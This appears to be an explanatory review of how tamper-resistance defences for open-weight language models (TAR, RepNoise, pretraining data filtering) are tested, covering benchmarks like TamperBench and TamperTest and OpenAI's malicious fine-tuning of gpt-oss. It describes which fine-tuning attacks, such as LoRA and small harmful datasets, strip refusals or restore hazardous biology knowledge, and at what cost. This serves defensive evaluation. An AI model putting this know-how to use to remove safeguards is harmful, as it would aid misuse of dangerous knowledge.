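| HumanEval, programming (% solved) | 54.7 | 21.1 |
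| SORRY-Bench, harmful requests (% complied with) | 22.2 | 32.2 |
| HEx-PHI, harmful requests (% complied with) | 4.3 | 18.8 |
| Harmless biology questions (perplexity of answers) | 3.8 | 16.4 |

The scores in the first five rows favour TAR. Because the model was so sensitive to the start-of-text token, Qi and colleagues ran each test with and without it and reported the better result. With the token, the second checkpoint scored 0.1% on GSM8K and solved none of the programming problems. The token changed the original model's scores on these two tests by less than four points.

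The last row comes from 100 basic questions, such as "What is microbiology?", that have nothing to do with weapons. The second checkpoint answered this one with a jumble of code fragments and words in several languages. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model, here the much older GPT-2, predicts a text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gives to the N tokens of an answer, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ).

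Fluent text is easier to predict, so it scores lower. The measure is crude, since repetitive text also scores low, but the garbled answers leave little doubt here. The first checkpoint had scored 5.0, so cleaning the data seems to have stopped the leak but made the model worse at harmless biology.

The increase in compliance with harmful requests is a problem for a safety method. The first checkpoint complied even more often, with 58.3% of the requests in SORRY-Bench. Qi and colleagues suggest that TAR's training may have overwritten some of the original refusal training. A developer who tested only for hazardous biology would have missed the increase.

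RepNoise had milder side effects. Rosati and colleagues gave their model harmless questions that sound dangerous, and the share it answered in full fell from 88% to 71%. Most of the difference came from partial refusals.

### Why a broken model can look safe

A multiple-choice test like WMDP-Bio is scored only on which of four letters the model makes most probable. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.0003, B 0.0001, C 0.0002 and D 0.0001, and spreads the rest over nonsense. It would begin a freely written answer with one of these letters less than once in a thousand times, yet the test records its answer as A. If the ranking of the letters is unrelated to the question, the model scores about 25%, the same as a model that has lost only its knowledge of biology. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) lists nonsensical behaviour among the known effects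 of some unlearning methods, so this is a practical concern.

Tamirisa and colleagues point out that overwriting a model with noise would make it very resistant to tampering, so they also measure general ability. One of their comparison methods, adapted from a defence called SOPHON, left the model unusable, with a score of 27.2% on the general questions before any attack. Its average WMDP-Bio score after attacks, 28.3%, therefore seemed better than TAR's 35.2% without showing that the method could protect a working model.

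However, they measured general ability with MMLU, which is also multiple-choice. A model that can still choose among four answers may be unable to write a coherent paragraph, and this is roughly what happened to the TAR model. Its MMLU score fell by about a sixth, while its score on GSM8K, which requires written solutions, fell by more than nine tenths.

Attack results need the same caution. Łucki and colleagues found prompts that restored most of the RMU model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio but didn't always restore its ability to hold a conversation. A high score after an attack shows only that the model can choose the right multiple-choice answers again, so evaluators also have to read what it writes to judge whether it would be useful to an attacker.

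## Setting the scope of a durability claim and reporting the worst case

After the tests, an evaluator still has to decide what claim the results support and how to report them. Qi and colleagues offer a checklist of five precautions:

1. Repeat each attack with different random seeds and report the defence's worst result.
2. Use attack code that many people already use and have tested.
3. Either limit the claim to attacks the defence can handle, or test everything the claim covers, including different learning rates, numbers of steps, datasets and warm-up lengths, and both full fine-tuning and LoRA.
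4. Run a broad set of common safety and ability benchmarks to catch side effects.
5. Be cautious about claiming "unlearning". Try other prompt formats, and fine-tune the model on unrelated data to see whether the knowledge comes back.

Testing everything a broad claim covers takes many runs. Suppose an evaluator tries five learning rates, four training lengths, four datasets, three warm-up lengths, and both full fine-tuning and LoRA. That makes 480 combinations, or 2,400 runs with five seeds each. At 40 minutes a run, roughly the time needed for a full-size attack on TAR, a single chip would need about 67 days. A large developer could run all of these, but many academic groups couldn't, and the list still leaves out optimisers and batch sizes, so in practice most claims will have to be narrower.

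### Accidents and attackers

Developers can narrow a durability claim by saying whom the safeguard is meant to stop. Qi and colleagues distinguish average-case safety, where an ordinary user fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose and may weaken its safeguards by accident, from worst-case security, where someone is trying to remove them. RepNoise and TAR are both meant to provide worst-case security, so Qi and colleagues re-tested them by that standard. They say that preventing accidents would still be progress, as long as developers make clear that the safeguard does only that.

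Qi et al. compare a well-scoped claim to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating means the safe can withstand an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating specifies the attacker's skill, tools and time, and doesn't cover explosives or longer attacks. A hypothetical equivalent for a language model might be: "WMDP-Bio accuracy stayed below 35% in all 200 fine-tuning runs, full or LoRA, on up to 50 million tokens of biology text."

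Resisting a small attack budget is less useful for a model than for a safe. A safe that holds for fifteen minutes may give a guard time to arrive, but nobody interrupts someone fine-tuning a downloaded model at home. A successful attacker can also publish the result, so nobody else has to repeat the work.

In a footnote, Qi and colleagues concede that a defence may be valuable if it raises attackers' costs on average, even if it adds no worst-case security, but they don't assess either defence by this standard. TAR did slow the attack in the 2026 tests by Rosati and colleagues, but a delay on the order of a hundred training steps would hardly deter anyone who already had the equipment and data.

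### Why the average can mislead

The main result in the first TAR paper was an average over 28 biosecurity attacks. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of them used the same fine-tuning approach and dataset with different settings, while the other eight used three other datasets. Only two of the 28 used LoRA, a method that largely broke the defence.

An invented example shows how much an average can hide. Suppose 26 attacks leave accuracy at 30% and two raise it to 65%. The average is

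(26 × 30 + 2 × 65) / 28 = 32.5%,

which looks close to guessing, but the worst case is 65%. Adding another 28 variants that end at 30% would lower the average to about 31%, although the defence would be no better. If the two successes were the only LoRA attacks, averaging within each type of attack first would give 47.5%. Qi and colleagues recommend taking such clusters into account, and giving more emphasis to the worst case when the claim is about security.

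The average across attacks is still useful because it estimates how well an attacker would do by trying only one attack, picked at random from the list. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports it alongside the worst case because it reflects how much searching an attacker might need to do.

The share of successful attacks shows this more directly. In the invented example, 2 of the 28 attacks work, so someone trying them in random order would need (28 + 1) / (2 + 1) ≈ 10 tries on average to find one that does. At 40 minutes each, that is less than seven hours on one chip.

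Averages are also useful for comparing defences that faced the same attacks. The revised paper by Tamirisa and colleagues still leads with an average of 35.2% for TAR after 26 attacks, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and 61.3% for the best rival in the main table. This is good evidence that TAR resists these attacks better than its rivals, but it doesn't show whether any attack broke TAR.

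A separate chart in the paper shows each attack individually, which makes weak spots easier to find. However, each figure is an average over three seeds. If two seeds ended at 30% and one at 65%, the chart would show about 42%, and readers couldn't tell that one run had succeeded.

### Shared test suites

Defence papers have mostly used their own attacks and measures, which makes their results hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best defences withstood several hundred in tests by other groups.

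TamperBench is shared software for attacking and scoring open-weight models. It includes nine attacks, some imitating harmless fine-tuning and others deliberate misuse. For each model and attack, an automated search tries 40 combinations of settings. It keeps the one that produces the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than a tenth. StrongREJECT scores harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on how far an answer complies and how specific and convincing it is.

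The limit on lost ability keeps the search from selecting a broken model that merely looks harmful. Without the limit, one attack on Qwen3-8B reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, and every one reached a worst-case harmfulness above 0.74. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. The undefended version reached 0.88. TAR lowered this by 0.12, the clearest improvement reported among the five, but it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. This is not a direct test of TAR's main claim, which is about biology knowledge, because TamperBench measures refusals here.

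They also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks. They then tried a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. This is closer to a user training on a dataset that happens to contain a few bad examples.

Against the weak attack, the Booster defence, with specially tuned settings, reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B. On the base version of Llama-3-8B, harmfulness was still 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, every defence in this comparison ended at 0.82 or higher. Booster's developers could therefore defend a durability claim only if they limited it to small amounts of harmful data and named the model.

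Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, focus on what happens during an attack. A defence that holds for 400 steps and then collapses is better than one that fails at step 50, but a test at the end of the attack would rate them the same. TamperTest therefore measures the model every 100 steps of a 500-step attack and calculates

score(t) = safety(t) × capability(t),

where safety is the share of WMDP-Bio questions the model gets wrong and capability is its average accuracy on three general benchmarks. The area under this curve is the tamper resistance integral. The published values are all below 1, so they appear to be averages over the length of the attack.

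| Model | Tamper resistance integral |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, undefended | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B with representation rerouting | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B with TAR | 0.145 |

Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activations during training so that it learns to behave safely anyway. The defended model's lead over the undefended model is too small to mean much. Changing the attack's batch size alone moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, each benchmark had only 100 questions, and the two models come from different Llama releases.

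TAR came last of the eleven models tested. The paper's text gives its score as 0.161, which would also be last. Its average safety was 0.917, which means it answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly. That is far worse than guessing, so TAR probably often failed to give a readable answer. Dahlgren and Muhamed conclude that it achieves safety by sacrificing its ability to work properly.

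Multiplying the two measures penalises a broken model, but the result can be hard to interpret. Qwen3 1.7B, which has no special defence, came second overall with 0.334, perhaps because such a small model knows little biology. The integral is also an average over time and over four attacks, so it can't replace a worst-case figure, because an attacker would keep the most useful version of the model from the most successful attack.

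Both suites mainly test fine-tuning, as the RepNoise and TAR papers did. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* (2026) raised attack success against such defences from under 10% to between 16% and 97% without fine-tuning, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) also found substantial increases in harmful answers without it. A developer who has tested only fine-tuning should therefore say so in the claim itself.

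### Filtering the training data

RepNoise and TAR try to suppress knowledge that the model already has. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to keep the model from learning it. They removed text about biology that could help someone build a weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stronger filter removed every pretraining document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the total. A milder version used a small classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the last phase of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the training computation and didn't noticeably reduce general ability.

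O'Brien and colleagues state the attack budget that their filtered models withstood, which was up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology text. The attacks included both full fine-tuning and LoRA. They describe this as more than ten times the resistance of the best defences applied after training.

Steps are a poor unit for such comparisons because the amount of text per step varies. Qi and colleagues' 1,000-step attack on TAR used larger batches of shorter passages. One can estimate computation as six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 3.05 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations for the attack on the filtered models.

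| | Attack on TAR | Attack on filtered models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Passages | 64,000 | 160,000 | 2.5 |
| Operations | 8.8 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 14 |

A claim that gives only the number of steps therefore leaves out most of what a reader needs.

O'Brien and colleagues also ran the test for hidden knowledge that Qi and colleagues recommend. They fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which contains little or nothing about bioweapons. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, scrambles a model's internal representations of harmful text. One would expect these results if filtering had kept the knowledge out and circuit breaking had only hidden it.

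Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so a model can do fairly well without knowing any biology. To address this, Qi et al. removed questions that three other models had answered correctly when shown only the options, and also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. Studies that use the standard test may be counting some test-taking skill as recovered knowledge.

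A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with hazardous information in the prompt. Filtering also seems to work better for precise facts than for tendencies such as producing toxic text, which a model can pick up from many sources. The unfiltered comparison model scored only about 50% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 70% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so filtering had less knowledge to keep out. The charts show the average and spread of four fine-tuning runs, not the worst run.

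### What an attack costs, and whether size helps

O'Brien and colleagues ask whether resistance to 10,000 steps is enough, and admit that it isn't very much in absolute terms. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour.

O'Brien and colleagues think that good data may be the greater obstacle. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. This is plausible, especially as dangerous data would be harder to assemble than a harmless stand-in. But once one group has paid this cost, others can copy the dataset or the retrained model. They also say that nobody yet understands well how the effort put into such data affects the success of the attack.

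The computing cost a safeguard can impose on an attacker is also limited, because nobody would pay more to remove the safeguard than to train an equivalent model from scratch. That limit falls as chips and training methods improve.

Some of this would matter less if filtering became more effective in larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found some evidence that it does. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their main method removes individual medical tokens rather than whole documents. The largest token-filtered model did no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Document filtering had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computation. Both effects grew with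 model size. Token filtering was also ten times more robust to fine-tuning attacks than a leading unlearning method.

It is hard to know how well this holds for much larger models. The factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model learned during pretraining, not how hard it would be to teach it medicine afterwards. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which could help an attacker. Rathi and Radford also worry that such models might learn from the few passages a filter misses.

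OpenAI saw no such benefit in gpt-oss, a far larger model. The company had roughly halved several biology datasets before training it, yet it did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such cut. This suggests that partial filtering achieves little, but it doesn't contradict the other two studies, which removed nearly all of the data.

Refusal-based safeguards don't seem to be more durable in larger models. In preliminary tests by Hossain and colleagues, a LoRA attack with 64 examples raised harmfulness to 0.93 in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and to 0.83 in the 8-billion version.

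### Measuring the tampered model itself

A developer can also avoid relying on the safeguard. OpenAI assumed that attackers would remove gpt-oss's refusals and asked how dangerous the resulting model would be. Its imagined attacker had technical expertise, specialist data and computing time worth at least a million dollars, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. That minimum is about ten thousand times the $100 estimated above for the attack on the filtered models.

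OpenAI first used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the answers the trainer wants, to train gpt-oss to refuse almost no unsafe requests. It then trained the model further on biology tasks with a web browser and on cybersecurity exercises. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the further-trained model did slightly better than the company's closed model o3 on one test and worse on the others. It performed about as well as o3 in tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and no better than o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its threshold for "High" risk, and these findings contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

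For a release decision, this evidence is more useful than a durability claim because it still holds if every safeguard fails. But it depends on OpenAI having found nearly the best attack. OpenAI acknowledges that its training data was small and incomplete, and that better tools might have brought out more of the model's ability. It was also evaluating its own product, although it consulted outside groups.

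The comparison with other open-weight models has a different problem, which is that OpenAI didn't fine-tune them in the same way. It therefore probably underestimated what they could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss added, which makes its conclusion that the added risk is small more cautious. However, OpenAI warns that a series of releases, each adding only a little risk, could reach a dangerous level. Developers therefore need to consider the absolute risk as well as the increase. If a tampered model crosses the threshold, this kind of test can no longer justify releasing it, and the developer would have to find a safeguard that withstands tampering or keep the weights private.
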